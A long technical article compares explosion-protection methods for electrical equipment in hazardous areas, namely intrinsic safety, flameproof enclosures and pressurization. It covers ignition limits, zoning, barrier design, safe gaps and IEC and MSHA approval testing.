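# Limiting energy or containing the explosion: explosion protection methods compared, and what they suggest for AI safeguards

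## What are the ways to stop electrical equipment from igniting an explosive atmosphere?

Explosion protection is the branch of engineering that keeps electrical and mechanical equipment from igniting flammable gas, vapour or dust. Refineries, chemical plants, grain elevators, spray-painting shops and coal mines rely on it because they run motors, switches and instruments in places where a leak can mix with air. Electrical equipment is a hazard there because it sparks and gets hot. Engineers call a mixture of air and flammable gas, vapour or dust an explosive atmosphere if flame spreads through it after ignition. A type of protection is a standardized method of keeping equipment from igniting the atmosphere around it. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which publishes the international standards in this field, recognizes 13 types, according to *Electrical Equipment Explosion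 Protection Research*, an overview from the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH).

A plant that processes natural gas, which is mostly methane, might have three pieces of electrical equipment in places where gas may leak. A level sensor measures how full a vessel is. A motor starter, the heavy-duty switch that connects a motor to its power supply, runs a nearby pump. An analyser cabinet holds the instruments that measure the composition of the product. Engineers usually use a different method of explosion protection for each.

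### Fuel, oxygen and an ignition source

An explosion needs a combustible substance, oxygen (normally from the air) and enough ignition energy in the same place at the same time. Pepperl+Fuchs' *Types of Protection for Electrical Apparatus*, a sensor manufacturer's handbook, shows these as the three sides of a triangle, and removing any one of them prevents an explosion.

Methane explodes only when it makes up roughly 5% to 15% of the air by volume, the range Kissell gives for US mines in *Facts About Methane That Are Important to Mine Safety*. Below 5% there is too little fuel to carry a flame, and above 15% there is too little air. A mixture above the upper limit is still dangerous because fresh air can dilute it into the explosive range. Methane that seeps from a crack in a mine roof starts out near 100% and must pass through the whole range before it is thin enough to be harmless. Good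 ventilation shortens the time this takes and keeps the explosive volume small, but it cannot prevent an explosive mixture from forming.

The exact limits depend on what a laboratory counts as an explosion. In *The limiting oxygen concentration and flammability limits of gases and gas mixtures*, Zlochower and Green sparked gas mixtures in a 120-litre sphere and counted a pressure rise of at least 7% as an explosion. Their limits for methane, 5.0% and 15.8%, were very close to the older figures. Their lower limit for hydrogen was 7%, whereas tests in tall tubes, which count any flame that rises far enough, had put it at 4%. The traditional US limits include no safety margin, so one has to be added separately. The US standard NFPA 69, for example, holds the fuel to a quarter of the lower limit, which for methane means 1.25%, or to 60% of the lower limit where automatic sensors and controls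 monitor the gas.

Flame also needs a minimum concentration of oxygen to spread. When Zlochower and Green added nitrogen to methane and air, flame stopped spreading once oxygen fell below about 11%, compared with 21% in air. Filling a small, closed space with nitrogen is therefore a good way to prevent an explosion, but a whole plant can't be filled with it because people have to breathe there.

Operators cannot guarantee that gas will never leak, but they can often keep electrical equipment away from it. IET's *Equipment & protective systems for use in potentially explosive atmospheres* (2017), a briefing from the UK's Institution of Engineering and Technology, gives installing equipment in a non-hazardous area, wherever possible, as the first choice. A furnace with an open flame will ignite any leak that reaches it, so HSE's *Hazardous Area Classification and Control of Ignition Sources*,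 guidance from the UK's Health and Safety Executive, tells operators to rely there on sound pipework and on quick detection and isolation of leaks. The level sensor, the pump's starter and the analyser also have to be near the process, but designers can do something about the way they ignite gas.

### How little it takes to ignite gas

The minimum ignition energy of a gas is the smallest spark energy that will ignite its most easily ignited mixture with air. The vendor page Heating and Process' *MIE Minimum Ignition Energy* lists it as about 0.3 millijoules for methane and between 0.011 and 0.017 millijoules for hydrogen. A one-gram paper clip gains about 0.3 millijoules by falling three centimetres. These figures are less precise than they look. *Statistical Analysis of Electrostatic Spark Ignition* (Bane and Shepherd, 2009) describes a shift among researchers towards treating ignition as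 probabilistic, which fits the scatter in test data better than a single threshold does. A circuit designer who wants sparks to be harmless should therefore stay well below the listed value.

Because gases differ so much, the standards sort them into gas groups. Group I is for mines, where the gas is methane. Groups IIA, IIB and IIC are for other industries, with requirements becoming stricter from IIA to IIC. Hydrogen is in IIC. Real gas streams do not always fit neatly into one group. The Energy Institute's *Predictions of minimum spark ignition energy and quenching distances* (2002) began with the question of how much hydrogen a hydrocarbon stream in a refinery or similar plant can contain before engineers should buy equipment built for hydrogen.

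A hot surface can ignite an explosive atmosphere without any spark. Methane is rather hard to ignite this way; Kissell cites hot-surface ignition temperatures from 630 to 1,220 °C, depending on the size of the surface. Coal dust ignites at much lower temperatures. In one set of laboratory studies, a layer of it ignited spontaneously at 160 °C, and burning dust can then ignite the methane. The US Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) therefore limits the surfaces of approved electrical equipment in coal mines to 150 °C. Other industries use six temperature classes, with surface limits that include 450 °C for T1, 135 °C for T4 and 85 °C for T6. The buyer picks a class whose limit is below the ignition temperature of the gas.

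### Zones and equipment protection levels

How much protection a device needs also depends on how often there will be gas around it. Area classification divides a plant into zones on that basis. HSE defines them for gas as follows:

- Zone 0: an explosive atmosphere is present continuously or for long periods.
- Zone 1: one is likely to occur in normal operation.
- Zone 2: one is unlikely in normal operation and, if it does occur, lasts only a short time.

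People have tried to turn these words into hours per year, but their figures differ. According to HSE, the most common values in Britain are more than 1,000 hours for Zone 0, 10 to 1,000 for Zone 1 and less than 10 for Zone 2, though no authority has officially adopted them. A NIOSH table gives the same figure for Zone 0, but 100 to 1,000 hours for Zone 1, 10 to 100 for Zone 2, and no protection required below 10. A spot with gas for 50 hours a year is therefore in Zone 1 on the British figures and Zone 2 on the American ones. If gas were present for only five hours a year, the spot would still need controls as Zone 2 on the British figures, but would need no protection on the American ones.

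A zone reflects only how likely gas is to be present, so a leak beside a crowded workshop and a leak beside an empty field get the same number if they happen equally often. The study that sets the zones also leaves out catastrophic failures such as a burst vessel, which operators have to consider separately. A stricter zone is not always safer. HSE describes a proposal to classify an aircraft hangar as Zone 1 although fuel that could give off flammable vapour would rarely be there. The floor needed regular sweeping, and a cleaning machine certified for Zone 1 was hard to find. HSE advised zoning the hangar realistically and writing special instructions for the rare days with volatile fuel, rather than keeping the strict zone and making a standing exception for an unprotected machine.

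A device's equipment protection level (EPL) grades how unlikely it is to ignite gas and determines which hazardous areas, or zones, it may be used in. Ga, the highest level, is allowed in any gas zone, Gb in Zones 1 and 2, and Gc in Zone 2 only. Mining equipment has its own levels, Ma and Mb. According to IEC's *Explosive atmospheres* (2014), the protection on Ga equipment must survive rare malfunctions, or two independent malfunctions.

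A short code on the equipment summarises all of this. A level sensor might be marked "Ex ia IIC T6 Ga". "Ex" means explosion-protected, "ia" is the type of protection (intrinsic safety, in its strictest form), "IIC" means the sensor is suitable even for hydrogen, "T6" means its surface stays at or below 85 °C, and "Ga" is its protection level. The motor starter could be marked "Ex db IIC T4 Gb" and the analyser cabinet "Ex pxb IIB T4 Gb". The cabinet has a less demanding gas group, and the only other difference is the type of protection: "db" is a flameproof enclosure, which contains an explosion, while "pxb" is a pressurised enclosure, which keeps the explosive gas out.

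### Three basic means

NIOSH names three basic means of explosion protection: keep the explosive mixture away from the circuitry, limit the circuitry's energy so that it cannot ignite the mixture, or contain the explosion so that it cannot spread to the surroundings. In *Protecting Hazardous Locations from Explosion*, a trade article for automation engineers, Smith (2022) calls these exclusion, energy limitation and containment.

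The level sensor suits energy limitation because it needs very little power. Designers can restrict its voltage, current and stored energy so that no spark from the sensor or its wiring could ignite the gas, even under specified faults. This method is called intrinsic safety (Ex i), and it does not require keeping gas away from the wiring.

Limiting the energy does not work for the motor starter, which has to switch the full current that the pump motor needs and makes an arc whenever its contacts open under load. Its designers contain the explosion instead, by putting the starter in a flameproof enclosure (Ex d). Gas can get into the box and the arc can ignite it, but the box withstands the explosion and cools the escaping gas so that the gas outside does not catch fire. US engineers use a similar type of enclosure, which they call explosion-proof.

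The analyser cabinet needs a different method. It may hold a lot of ordinary electronics, which nobody wants to redesign circuit by circuit or bolt inside a heavy box that technicians cannot easily open. A pressurized enclosure (Ex p) works by exclusion, keeping clean air or inert gas inside at slightly more than the outside pressure so that flammable gas cannot enter. Smith notes that this method can be scaled up to protect entire control rooms.

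Several other types of protection belong to the same families. Increased safety (Ex e), common in terminal boxes, uses extra insulation and secure connections to prevent sparks and excessive heat. Encapsulation (Ex m) is a form of exclusion that uses a solid compound to encase the parts that could ignite gas.

Some methods don't fit neatly into one family. Increased safety prevents ignition without limiting the circuit's energy, so it has no obvious place in NIOSH's list. Pepperl+Fuchs groups it with intrinsic safety under a broader heading, preventing ignition sources from becoming active. Powder filling (Ex q) fits two families. Fine beads fill the free space around the electrical parts and keep most of the gas out, and if the remaining gas ignites, the beads absorb the heat and put out the flame. The three families are still clear enough for the sensor, the starter and the cabinet.

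### What "prevent or contain" leaves out

The field's own documents sometimes reduce the three families to two. The general standard for this equipment, in the edition that IEC (2026) published in June, singles out two kinds of protection for additional testing: those that depend on quenching a flame, such as flameproof enclosures, and those that depend on limiting energy, such as intrinsic safety. The US approval rules for electric mine equipment went further and gave designers two options, making the equipment intrinsically safe or putting it in an explosion-proof enclosure, as MSHA's *Testing, Evaluation, and Approval of Electric Motor-Driven Mine Equipment and Accessories* (2024) explains. From January 2025, that 2024 rule also allowed the use of eight consensus standards. The list in the online federal code, eCFR's *Approved (incorporated by reference) voluntary consensus standards*,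 now includes a standard for encapsulation but still none for pressurization.

Limiting energy prevents ignition, while containment deals with its results. Pressurization also prevents ignition while it works, but it does so by removing the fuel. The electrical equipment in the cabinet remains as capable of igniting gas as it would be on an office desk, so classifying a method as prevention doesn't tell us whether the equipment itself is safe.

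| | Level sensor (Ex i) | Analyser cabinet (Ex p) | Motor starter (Ex d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can gas reach the circuit? | Yes | No, while pressure holds | Yes |
| Can the circuit ignite gas? | No, within the stated faults | Yes | Yes |
| Can an explosion occur? | No | No, while pressure holds | Yes, inside the box |
| What must stay in order? | The parts and wiring that limit energy | The supply of clean air or inert gas | The box and its joints |

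The sensor and the cabinet both count as "prevention", but the cabinet resembles the starter in that each has a live ignition source inside, with a barrier between it and the gas. The starter's barrier is a metal box, which can be damaged or carelessly maintained but needs no continuous supply of anything. The cabinet depends on a flow of air that somebody has to keep providing from a place where the air is clean. Gas can also seep in while the cabinet is switched off, so operators have to flush it with clean gas (called purging) before they turn the power back on.

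According to Pepperl+Fuchs, a loss of overpressure in a pressurized enclosure must set off an alarm, and in Zone 1 any ordinary, unprotected equipment inside must also shut down. If the air compressor at the gas plant failed, the analyser would therefore shut down, while the level sensor and the motor starter would keep running safely.

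## How does intrinsic safety keep a spark from igniting gas?

The level sensor at the gas plant sits on a vessel in the hazardous area, but it is powered by a cable from a control room. A low-powered sensor is not enough on its own, because a fault could put the control room's mains electricity onto the sensor's wires, where it could easily ignite gas. The 2023 edition of IEC's intrinsic safety standard limits the energy in all wiring exposed to the explosive atmosphere as well as in the equipment, and the limit has to hold when a wire breaks or two wires touch.

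### The barrier

A device called a barrier limits the electrical energy that the control room can send down the cable. The simplest kind contains a fuse, some Zener diodes and a resistor. The diodes connect the sensor's supply line to earth. They are wired in reverse, so they block current until the voltage across them reaches a set value, and then conduct.

In normal operation, a 24 V supply feeds the sensor through the fuse and the resistor, and the diodes stay off because 24 V is too low to make them conduct. If a fault connects the mains to the supply line, the diodes conduct, holding the line at 28 V or less and diverting the current to earth until the fuse blows. The fuse must blow before the diodes burn out. The resistor, between the diodes and the sensor, limits the current that 28 V can drive into the hazardous area, even if the two wires there touch.

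The diodes are useless without a good connection to earth, so the installation instructions from Pepperl+Fuchs require an earth path of less than 1 ohm. The IEC also calls for the barrier to be sealed as a single unit, so that nobody can replace a part with the wrong one.

A certificate for one make of barrier, MASC's *Z-Series Shunt Zener Diode Safety Barriers*, lists a model with a 50 mA fuse, a maximum of 28 V and a resistance of at least 301 ohms. It can therefore pass at most 93 mA (28 V ÷ 301 ohms) to the hazardous area.

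### Energy stored beyond the barrier

The barrier's resistor does not limit energy already stored in the cable and sensor beyond it. Two conductors side by side in a cable act as a capacitor, and the sensor's electronics contain more capacitors. If the wires touch, this capacitance discharges straight into the spark. The energy it holds is ½CV², where C is the capacitance and V the voltage. Cables and coils also have inductance, which stores energy of ½LI² in a magnetic field, where L is the inductance and I the current. When a wire breaks, that energy keeps current flowing across the gap.

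A circuit with a small current can still store enough energy to ignite gas, as one of IEC's worked examples shows. In mining equipment, a 30 V battery feeds a 10-microfarad capacitor through a 10,000-ohm resistor. The resistor limits the battery's current to 3 mA, but the charged capacitor holds 4.5 millijoules, about 15 times the minimum ignition energy of methane. With the usual safety factor, the limit is 3 microfarads, so the circuit fails. The designer could use a smaller capacitor, or keep the original one and put a second resistor in series with it, so that any discharge into a spark passes through that resistor. By IEC's formula, about 66 ohms would be enough, provided nothing could short-circuit the new resistor.

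Each barrier therefore comes with limits on the capacitance and inductance that may be connected to it. A wastewater pump manual from Kessel gives a capacitance limit of 0.083 microfarads for a barrier of 28 V, 93 mA and 300 ohms in the hydrogen group. At 200 picofarads per metre, a common design figure, about 400 metres of cable would reach that limit. The engineer adds the cable's values to the sensor's and compares the totals with the barrier's limits. If the equipment without the cable has at least 1% of both the allowed capacitance and the allowed inductance, IEC halves both limits, because the two kinds of stored energy can reinforce each other.

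### How testers find the limits

IEC's ignition limits come from experiments with a spark test apparatus. A rotating holder drags tungsten wires across a cadmium disc in a chamber of explosive gas, repeatedly making and breaking the circuit. For the hydrogen group, the gas is about 21% hydrogen in air. A direct-current circuit passes if the gas doesn't ignite in 400 revolutions, which take about five minutes. Before and after each test, the testers check that the apparatus is sensitive enough by running a calibration circuit that has to ignite the gas. For mining equipment, MSHA uses the same apparatus with methane.

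A circuit that passes the test could still ignite gas. If each revolution is an independent trial, 400 revolutions without an ignition are consistent, at 95% confidence, with a chance of ignition as high as about 1 in 130 per revolution. This is one reason for the safety factor. Testers usually multiply the current by 1.5 before the test, or the voltage if the circuit is capacitive, so the real circuit is much milder than the one that passed. In an inductive circuit, 1.5 times the current means 2.25 times the stored energy.

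Designers of simple circuits can skip the test and use IEC's tables, which summarise many such tests. At 28 V in the hydrogen group, the maximum current in the tables is 180 mA with no safety factor and 120 mA with a factor of 1.5. The barrier's 93 mA gives a factor of 1.93, which matches the figure on its certificate.

The energies behind these limits are higher than the minimum ignition energies in the previous section. IEC uses 40 microjoules for the hydrogen group, compared with a listed minimum of 11 to 17 for hydrogen, and 525 microjoules for mines, compared with about 300 for methane. The IEC figures are higher because laboratories measure the minimum with electrodes set at the best distance for ignition, whereas two wires that have only just touched or parted absorb some of the spark's heat. The limits are therefore reliable only for sparks like those in the apparatus.

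### What 0.65 watts can run

No load can receive the full 28 V and 93 mA at the same time. A short circuit takes the full current at almost no voltage, while a disconnected wire has the full voltage but no current. The power is greatest in a matched load, one with the same resistance as the barrier, which gets half the voltage and half the current (14 V × 46.5 mA, or 0.65 W).

The barrier can deliver enough power for a level sensor. Many industrial sensors signal their reading by drawing between 4 and 20 mA. A 300-ohm barrier can have a total resistance of up to 327 ohms, according to a data sheet from the distributor Farnell. At 20 mA, it would drop 6.5 V of a 24 V supply, leaving 17.5 V, or 0.35 W, for the cable, the receiving instrument and the sensor. A 1 kW pump motor would need about 1,500 times the power the barrier can deliver, and a 100 W heater would need about 150 times.

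A better choice of resistor makes little difference. The table below gives the power delivered to a matched load, calculated from the currents IEC permits at 28 V with the safety factor of 1.5.

| Gas group | Permitted current | Greatest power |
|---|---|---|
| IIC (hydrogen) | 120 mA | 0.8 W |
| IIB | 299 mA | 2.1 W |
| IIA | 396 mA | 2.8 W |
| I (mines) | 515 mA | 3.6 W |

Lowering the voltage helps more, at least in theory. At 12.1 V, IEC allows 3.33 A in the hydrogen group, which would give about 10 W. But a current that large stores a lot of energy in even a small inductance, so with the safety factor, the circuit's inductance could be no more than about 3 microhenries, which a few metres of cable would reach. Heat is also a problem, because IEC accepts wiring and circuit-board tracks for temperature class T4 without further checks only if they give off no more than 1.3 W. In practice,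 conventional intrinsic safety usually stays below 2 W, according to Powder & Bulk Solids' *Intrinsic Safety without Power Limits*. Pepperl+Fuchs' *Intrinsic Safety Type of Protection* lists sensors, actuators, measuring instruments, smartphones and tablets as suitable equipment.

### Counting faults

Intrinsically safe equipment has to remain safe when some of its own parts fail. IEC has three levels:

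- ia: safe with two counted faults. The safety factor is 1.5 with up to one fault and 1.0 with two. This level is suitable for Zone 0.
- ib: safe with one counted fault, with a factor of 1.5 throughout. It is suitable for Zone 1.
- ic: safe in normal operation, with no counted faults and a factor of 1.0. It is suitable for Zone 2 only.

A counted fault is the failure of a part that meets the standard's construction rules. In ia and ib equipment, such a part must generally run at no more than two-thirds of its rated voltage, current and power. If a part does not meet the rules, the assessor assumes that it fails in the worst way and does not count that failure toward the allowed faults. IEC treats some parts and connections as infallible, which means the assessor can ignore certain failures. A fault and any further faults it causes count as one.

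In a barrier, this determines the number of diodes. With three diodes side by side, any two can fail and the third still limits the voltage, which is enough for ia. IEC also accepts two diodes for ia if the manufacturer has put them through specified routine tests, in which case the assessor has to consider the failure of only one.

An ia circuit can survive any two counted faults, but nobody has to estimate how often two such faults happen together. The levels do not correspond to calculated probabilities, and IEC does not allow assessors to use failure rates for semiconductors.

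### What the method assumes

Energy limitation works only if the designer knows about all the energy in the circuit, and some of it is easy to miss. A piezoelectric part generates a voltage when something hits it, so testers strike the equipment and measure the resulting energy, which must not exceed 50 microjoules in the hydrogen group. Catalytic gas sensors, which detect gas by burning a little of it on a heated surface, can ignite hydrogen with no electrical input. Limiting voltage or current can't prevent this, because the energy comes from the gas itself, so the 2023 edition no longer allows intrinsic safety as protection for these sensors in hydrogen. Battery cells are harder to deal with because they carry stored energy into the hazardous area.

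The counted faults also have to be the ones that matter, and IEC's view of which ones do changes over time. The 2023 edition stopped treating a breakdown between a relay's coil and its contacts as a counted fault, and added rules for supercapacitors. According to the foreword, such changes should not normally affect equipment already on the market. An older device can therefore stay in service even though it relies on assumptions that IEC has since revised.

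Finally, the wiring has to stay separate from other circuits. A barrier in the control room can't limit the energy from a mains cable that touches the sensor's cable further along. Installers have to mark intrinsically safe cables and keep their terminals apart from others. Pepperl+Fuchs, for example, advises a gap of 50 mm. Separation is the hardest assumption for a designer to guarantee, because it depends on everyone who opens a junction box during the life of the plant, and intrinsic safety allows them to do so with the circuit live.

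### Cutting a spark short

A spark needs time as well as power to ignite gas. If electronics could detect a spark as it formed and switch off the supply quickly enough, the circuit could carry much more power the rest of the time. At the Hannover trade fair in 2008, Pepperl+Fuchs presented such a system, called DART (Dynamic Arc Recognition and Termination), and the British manufacturer MTL showed a similar one, as Control Global reported. DART detects the characteristic rate of change in current when a fault begins. It then cuts the power within microseconds, according to Magazine Industry USA's *DART Is Becoming Reality* (2010). *Intrinsic safety* (Del, 2011) gives its normal output as 8 to 50 W.

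DART has very little time to react, because a 50 W supply delivers 40 microjoules in less than a microsecond, although a new spark takes only part of that power. The circuit's safety also depends on DART detecting the fault and reacting to it, whereas a resistor limits the current whether or not there is a fault. Until DART reacts, far more power is available than a conventional barrier would allow.

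Germany's national metrology institute, PTB, developed the tests for DART and in 2008 formed a consortium with Pepperl+Fuchs to standardize the idea as Power-i, according to CPP's *dart fieldbus causes a sensation*. PTB certified the first product, which powers a network of field instruments, for Zone 1 and the hydrogen group, according to PCNE's *Intrinsically safe power*. In 2015, IEC published a technical specification for Power-i. It excludes level ia, so equipment for Zone 0 cannot use it. It also excludes any circuit under software control and limits ib equipment in the hydrogen group to 32 V.

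Power-i has remained separate from the main standard. The 2023 edition of that standard, which became a European standard in December 2024, does not list the Power-i specification among the documents it relies on. Unlike earlier editions, it allows transistors and similar controlled semiconductors to limit the current in ia circuits. This gives designers more freedom in how they limit the energy, but the ignition limits still apply. Designers who use these semiconductors have to show that the circuit is safe both in its steady state and during the brief surge before the limiter acts.

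Even 50 W would be far too little for the gas plant's pump, so its motor starter still needs a flameproof enclosure.

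## How does a flameproof enclosure hold an explosion inside?

When gas explodes inside the motor starter's flameproof enclosure, the box has to withstand the pressure and keep the gas outside from catching fire.

### From a leak to an explosion in the box

Suppose a valve near the pump starts to leak gas. While the pump runs, the starter warms the air in its box, and some of that air expands out through the joint around the cover. When the pump stops, the remaining air cools and contracts, which draws outside air and leaked gas into the box. After enough cycles, the box can hold an explosive mixture, which ignites the next time the contacts arc.

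The flame spreads through the box in a fraction of a second. The burning gas has almost no room to expand, so its pressure rises. Methane burning in air in a closed vessel can reach at most 7.17 bar (104 psi) above atmospheric pressure, unless turbulence or the shape of the interior speeds up the burning, according to *Thermal Runaway Pressures of Iron Phosphate Lithium-Ion Cells* (Dubaniewicz, Zlochower and colleagues, 2020). At that point the total pressure is about eight times the starting pressure, and the average gas temperature is more than 2,000 °C. The fastenings on a round cover 40 cm across would have to hold a force equal to the weight of about nine tonnes.

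The pressure also drives gas out through the joints. Each joint is a flame path, a long, narrow gap between metal surfaces. The layer of gas in the gap is so thin that it loses heat to the metal faster than burning can replace it, and the flame goes out. The gas leaves the joint still hot, in a thin, fast jet that mixes with the cold gas outside. The jet may warm the outside gas enough for it to begin reacting, but if the jet is thin enough, the mixing cools the gas before it ignites.

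The last step depends on mixing outside the box, so a wall or pipe close to a flat joint can interfere with the jet. IEC therefore specifies a minimum distance between such joints and any obstruction.

### Why the box is not sealed

Relieving pressure can't be the main purpose of the gaps, although AEMT's *Ex Explained #2* (2026), a guide from a trade association for repairers of electrical machines, explains them that way and says the box would eventually rupture if the hot gas could not escape. US mining rules require an explosion-proof enclosure to withstand at least 150 psi, as Dubaniewicz and colleagues note, so it should survive a methane explosion of 104 psi even if no gas escaped. IEC also does not allow an intentional gap in a flat joint, except on quick-opening doors.

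The enclosure has gaps because a sealed box is hard to make and harder to keep sealed. Technicians need to open the cover, cables have to enter, and a motor's shaft has to turn. A rubber gasket could close the gap around a cover, but it ages, and someone may leave it out after a repair. The IEC allows gaskets to keep out water and dust, but the metal joint has to meet the requirements without them.

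*Understanding Flameproof Enclosure “d”* (2025), a short guide from the Slovenian certification body SIQ Ljubljana, traces flameproof enclosures to miners' lamps of the early 19th century, which had a wire mesh to stop the flame from igniting methane outside. In the early 1900s, the German mining engineer Carl Beyling tested enclosed motors and switchgear in explosive methane mixtures and found that a strong box with wide, close-fitting flanges could contain the flame. IEC published its first standard for flameproof enclosures in 1957.

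### The maximum experimental safe gap

How narrow the joint has to be depends on the gas. The IEC defines the maximum experimental safe gap as the widest gap that lets no explosion through in ten tests, in a joint 25 mm long from inside to outside. Testers fill a small chamber and the space around it with the same mixture, ignite the mixture in the chamber and watch whether the gas outside catches fire. They then repeat the test with different gaps. The standard method uses gas at 20 °C and normal atmospheric pressure (101.3 kPa).

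Standard tables give safe gaps of about 1.1 mm for methane, 0.9 mm for propane, 0.65 mm for ethylene and 0.3 mm for hydrogen. Gases with a safe gap of 0.9 mm or more belong to group IIA, those at 0.5 mm or less to group IIC, and those in between to IIB. Intrinsic safety uses the same groups, although the two methods depend on different properties of the gas. Hydrogen needs only about a twentieth of the spark energy that methane needs to ignite, but its safe gap is about a quarter of methane's.

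The measured safe gap also depends on the test apparatus. In *A Comparison of 'Standard' Methods*, HSE researcher Phillips compared results from the 20-millilitre sphere that became the international standard, an 8-litre sphere used in Britain and Germany, and an apparatus from the US testing company Underwriters' Laboratories. The Underwriters' Laboratories results differed from those of the spheres. In that apparatus, the space outside the explosion chamber was smaller than the chamber itself, so the gas there was more confined than it would be around a real enclosure.

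Many gas streams are mixtures that nobody has tested. Brandes and Redeker (2002), in *Maximum experimental safe gap of binary and ternary mixtures*, used about 150 measurements at PTB to develop a way to estimate a mixture's safe gap from how much oxygen each component needs to burn. The Energy Institute study of hydrogen in hydrocarbon streams instead simulated how a flame starts, and calculated the ignition energy and the quenching distance (the narrowest space through which a flame can spread). Methane blended with hydrogen came close to ethylene only at about 60% hydrogen, and propane blended with hydrogen only at about 70%. The study concluded that the existing limit of 30% hydrogen was conservative.

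### From the safe gap to the joint

A real joint has to be much tighter than the safe gap, because ten tests without a failure are consistent, at 95% confidence, with a chance as high as about 1 in 4 that the next explosion gets through. The table below compares the safe gaps with the largest gaps that the 2007 edition of IEC's flameproof standard allows in a flat joint with a 25 mm flame path, on a box of more than 2 litres.

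| Gas group | Typical gas | Safe gap | Largest permitted gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Methane (mines) | 1.1 mm | 0.50 mm |
| IIA | Propane | 0.9 mm | 0.40 mm |
| IIB | Ethylene | 0.65 mm | 0.20 mm |
| IIC | Hydrogen | 0.3 mm | 0.04 mm |

A shorter flame path gives the gas less time to cool, so the gap has to be narrower. If the path in the IIA box were 12.5 mm instead of 25 mm, the largest permitted gap would fall from 0.40 to 0.20 mm. A bigger box pushes out more hot gas, so the limits also depend on volume. A IIA box of up to 0.1 litres can have a 6 mm path with a 0.30 mm gap, but a box of more than 2 litres must have a longer path.

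The table also shows why a box rated for propane may fail in hydrogen. Its gap can be as wide as 0.40 mm, and a hydrogen explosion inside can ignite the gas outside through a gap wider than about 0.3 mm. A carefully made box might still stop the flame, since flat surfaces bolted together usually fit more closely than the limit requires, but nobody has tested it with hydrogen. Hydrogen also burns much faster than propane, so the pressure in the box can rise faster than it did in the approval tests.

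A 0.04 mm gap is less than half the thickness of office paper, and a large flat cover is hard to machine that accurately. Cylindrical joints, in which one part slides into another, are easier because IEC allows them a wider gap, 0.15 mm in group IIC with a 25 mm path. Threaded joints need at least five engaged threads. According to *Considerations regarding Ex d IIB + H2 method of protection* (Magyari, Moldovan and Rad, 2022), engineers came to believe that IIC areas always require cylindrical flame paths, which usually means a round box.

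For plants that have hydrogen but no acetylene, the other main gas in group IIC, a manufacturer can have a box tested for group IIB and hydrogen and mark it "IIB + H2" instead of IIC. Such a box can have a large flat cover, whereas for acetylene IEC allows flat joints only in boxes of up to half a litre. The gas plant's starter is marked IIC, so its cover needs a threaded or cylindrical joint, even though natural gas alone would not require one.

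These dimensions change from time to time. IEC replaced the 2007 edition with a seventh edition in 2014, and voting on an eighth ran from July to September 2026, according to Certifico's *IEC 60079-1:2026 Pre-release version* (2026). AEMT points out that repairers must check each box against the edition that applied when it was certified.

### The approval tests

For approval, a box needs a joint with the right dimensions, and testers must also set off explosions inside a sample that has already been through impact and other strength tests. The 2007 edition of the IEC's standard sets out three stages of testing.

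In the first stage, testers measure the explosion pressure. They fill the box with a specified mixture at atmospheric pressure, ignite it and record the peak. A box for mines gets three tests with 9.8% methane, a group IIA box three with 4.6% propane, and a group IIB box three with 8% ethylene. A group IIC box gets six tests, three with 31% hydrogen and three with 14% acetylene. The laboratory positions the spark and the sensors to find the highest pressure, which becomes the reference pressure.

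In the second stage, testers apply 1.5 times the reference pressure, usually for at least ten seconds. A sample box with a reference pressure of 7 bar would have to withstand 10.5 bar with no permanent change to its joints or other damage that affects its protection. The manufacturer then normally pressure-tests every box it makes. To skip this test, the sample has to withstand four times the reference pressure, or 28 bar, which leaves a margin for a weak casting or weld in a later box.

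The third stage checks that the explosion stays inside. Testers remove any gaskets, place the box in a chamber, fill both with the same explosive mixture and ignite it in the box. The sample's flat and cylindrical flame paths can be at most 15% longer than the minimum the manufacturer specifies, so a sample with unusually long paths can't be used. For groups I, IIA and IIB, testers repeat the explosion five times, usually with a mixture that can ignite gas through a narrower gap than the group's typical gas can. This mixture provides a safety margin that repetition alone would not.

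MSHA tests mining equipment differently. Its procedure, the Electrical Safety Division's *Requirements for Explosion Testing per 30 CFR, 18.62* (2005), normally calls for at least 16 explosions with gas inside and outside the box, and testers check both pressure and flame in each one. Most use 9.6% methane, which is close to the mixture that gives the highest pressure. Two use about 7% methane, and two include coal dust because it is common in mines. Testers run some explosions with dummy components in the box and others with it empty. In larger boxes, they also move the spark between the ends and the centre.

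| | IEC (2007 edition) | MSHA (2005 procedure) |
|---|---|---|
| Gas | A mixture for each gas group | Methane or natural gas, sometimes with coal dust |
| Explosions | Three or more for pressure, then separate tests for flame | At least 16, checked for both |
| Strength | 1.5 times the measured pressure, or 4 times | Twice the highest measured pressure if any peak is above 125 psi |
| Flame outside | The outside gas must not ignite | The outside gas must not ignite, and no flame may emerge |

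To pass MSHA's tests, a box must also prevent "afterburning", which happens when the burnt gas cools, its pressure falls, and fresh gas enters from outside and burns. The box's flat surfaces must not bend permanently by more than 0.040 inches per foot (about 3 mm per metre).

A sample record attached to the procedure shows a passing test. Peak pressures were 58 to 61 psi at about 9.6% methane, well below the theoretical 104 psi, and 41 to 43 psi at 7.1%. Coal dust made almost no difference. No flame, sparks or smoke appeared in any of the 16 explosions. By the same reasoning as before, that result is still consistent with a chance of about 1 in 6 that the next explosion escapes the enclosure, so the mining tests also rely on joints that are tighter than they need to be.

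Cold weather can make an explosion stronger. At −40 °C, a box holds about 26% more gas than at 20 °C and the same pressure, so more fuel burns and the peak pressure is higher. For equipment used below −20 °C, IEC lets laboratories test the box cold, test it warm with compressed gas, or, if the box is small and simple, multiply the warm result by a fixed factor. At −40 °C the factor is 1.45, more than the extra gas alone would suggest.

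*Considerations regarding the determination of explosion pressure at normal ambient temperature* (2025) describes tests at INSEMEX, Romania's institute for mine safety and explosion protection. Researchers there compared explosion pressures in one sample in two configurations, at normal temperature and at −40 °C, with both ethylene and hydrogen. Testing two configurations is sensible because the inside of an enclosure also affects the pressure.

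### Pressure piling

The most dangerous effect of a box's interior is pressure piling. It can occur when a large component divides the starter's box into two compartments joined by a narrow passage. If a spark ignites the gas in the first compartment, the burning gas expands and pushes unburnt gas through the passage, which raises the pressure in the second compartment before the flame arrives. The flame then ignites gas that is already compressed. If that gas is at twice atmospheric pressure, the peak explosion pressure can be nearly twice as high as usual.

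The gas also burns faster, partly because its flow through the passage is turbulent. Testers can therefore recognise pressure piling from the pressure record. IEC tells them to presume it if the pressure takes less than 5 milliseconds to rise, or if one test in a series gives at least 1.5 times the pressure of another. They must then run at least five tests with each gas instead of three. For group IIB they must also add five tests with a mixture of hydrogen and methane, because ethylene no longer represents the worst case.

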